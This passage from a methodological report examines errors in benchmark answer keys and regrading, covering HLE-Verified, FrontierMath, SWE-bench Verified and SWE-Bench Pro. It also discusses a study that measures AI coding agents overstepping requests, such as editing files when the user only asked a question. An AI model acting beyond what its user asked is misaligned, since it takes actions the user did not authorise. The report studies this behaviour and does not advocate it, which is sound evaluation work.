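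In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba has since checked the whole exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, while 689 remain uncertain. A revision could change the question or the worked solution rather than the answer, so the 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

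Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the changes, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other items hardly moved, about a quarter of the items had such an error. However, the reviewers could see answers from AI models and may sometimes have been swayed by them. Wrongly changing a key to match the models would also have raised the scores.

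A wrong answer key produces a wrong gold label only when the AI's answer matches the key or is actually correct. If the AI gives a different wrong answer, the label "incorrect" is still right. The share of wrong labels in a judging experiment can therefore be lower than the share of wrong keys.

FrontierMath shows how far off an early estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be. Epoch AI, a research organization, built the benchmark from original problems that can take a mathematician hours or days. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the estimated error rate at release as 7%. In that article, Epoch AI estimated that current models could solve at most 70% of the problems over many attempts. It allowed 10% for errors and inferred that the remaining 20% were probably out of their reach.

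According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that the corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Some of the errors may have been minor, and models may have solved some of the faulty problems anyway. But if a third of the problems were unsolvable as written, the earlier subtraction would leave none that were too difficult for the models, and their apparent limit may have come largely from errors in the answer key.

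Programming benchmarks use automated tests as their gold labels, and the tests can be wrong as well. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

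Most of the flawed tests rejected programs that worked. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. If a judge ran a program without that function, saw that it worked and accepted it, the judge would be right but would be marked wrong.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 had trouble with. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500. The 362 problems it didn't examine may contain more flaws, including tests so lenient that they pass faulty programs. An audit restricted to failures is unlikely to find many such tests.

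### When the regrader is wrong

Three experts had independently reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem in 2024 to remove faulty ones, but they missed the flaws found in the 2026 audit. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two ways of reviewing the problems that an automated filter had flagged. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. Groups of five engineers, who formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, found 34.1% to be broken.

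Much of the difference may come from tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. To notice a missing test, a reviewer has to think of a mistake that nobody has made yet, so reviewers could easily differ. Neither figure is obviously right, and a careful experimenter would report both.

Regraders can also apply the wrong standard. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) studied whether AI coding agents do more than the user asked for. AI judges read transcripts of the agents' work and decided whether a specified kind of overstepping had occurred. To check the judges, a human annotator graded 30 transcripts without seeing the verdicts, and could answer "can't tell".

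The annotator chose "can't tell" twice and agreed with the AI judges on 25 of the other 28. In all three disagreements, the user had only asked a question, and the agent had edited a file while answering it. The annotator didn't count these edits because they changed only comments or documentation, but under the written instructions, any file edit counted. Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread the instructions and that the AI judges were right.

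Under the instructions as written, the AI judge's three disputed verdicts were correct. Automatically treating the human's verdict as the gold label would have counted them as errors, and only an estimated 55% of the judge's positive verdicts would have been scored as correct.

The disagreement may still point to a real problem with the instructions, which may cover behavior that few people would call overstepping. Many users wouldn't mind an extra comment in a file. Lim and Neo acknowledge that a threshold for harmless edits would change what they were measuring. They also settled the disagreements themselves after seeing both verdicts, and only one person did the grading. A second annotator working blind would have helped show whether the first was careless or the instructions were easy to misread.

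Regraders should therefore practice on a few examples before they start, and explain each verdict in writing. Without the annotator's written reasons, Lim and Neo might have seen only that the two graders disagreed on three of ten transcripts for one kind of behavior, and mistaken this for evidence that the behavior is hard to judge.

### Items that the experts can't settle

After regrading, some items will still have no agreed answer. Researchers usually drop them, which makes sense for ranking AI models but removes the most relevant cases from a study of verification limits. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. This gave them reliable labels, but it meant they could not find questions that careful readers can't settle.

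The 689 uncertain items in HLE-Verified show why such cases need sorting first. Zhai and colleagues put an item in this group if settling it would take unusual assumptions, outside references or expertise they didn't have, or if their experts couldn't agree, and they recorded the reason for each item. A question that makes sense only under an unstated assumption has no answer to verify, so failure on it is uninformative. One that needs a rarer kind of specialist may be easy for that specialist. The best candidates for a verification limit are well-posed questions on which the right specialists, with as much time as they want, still can't tell whether an answer is correct.
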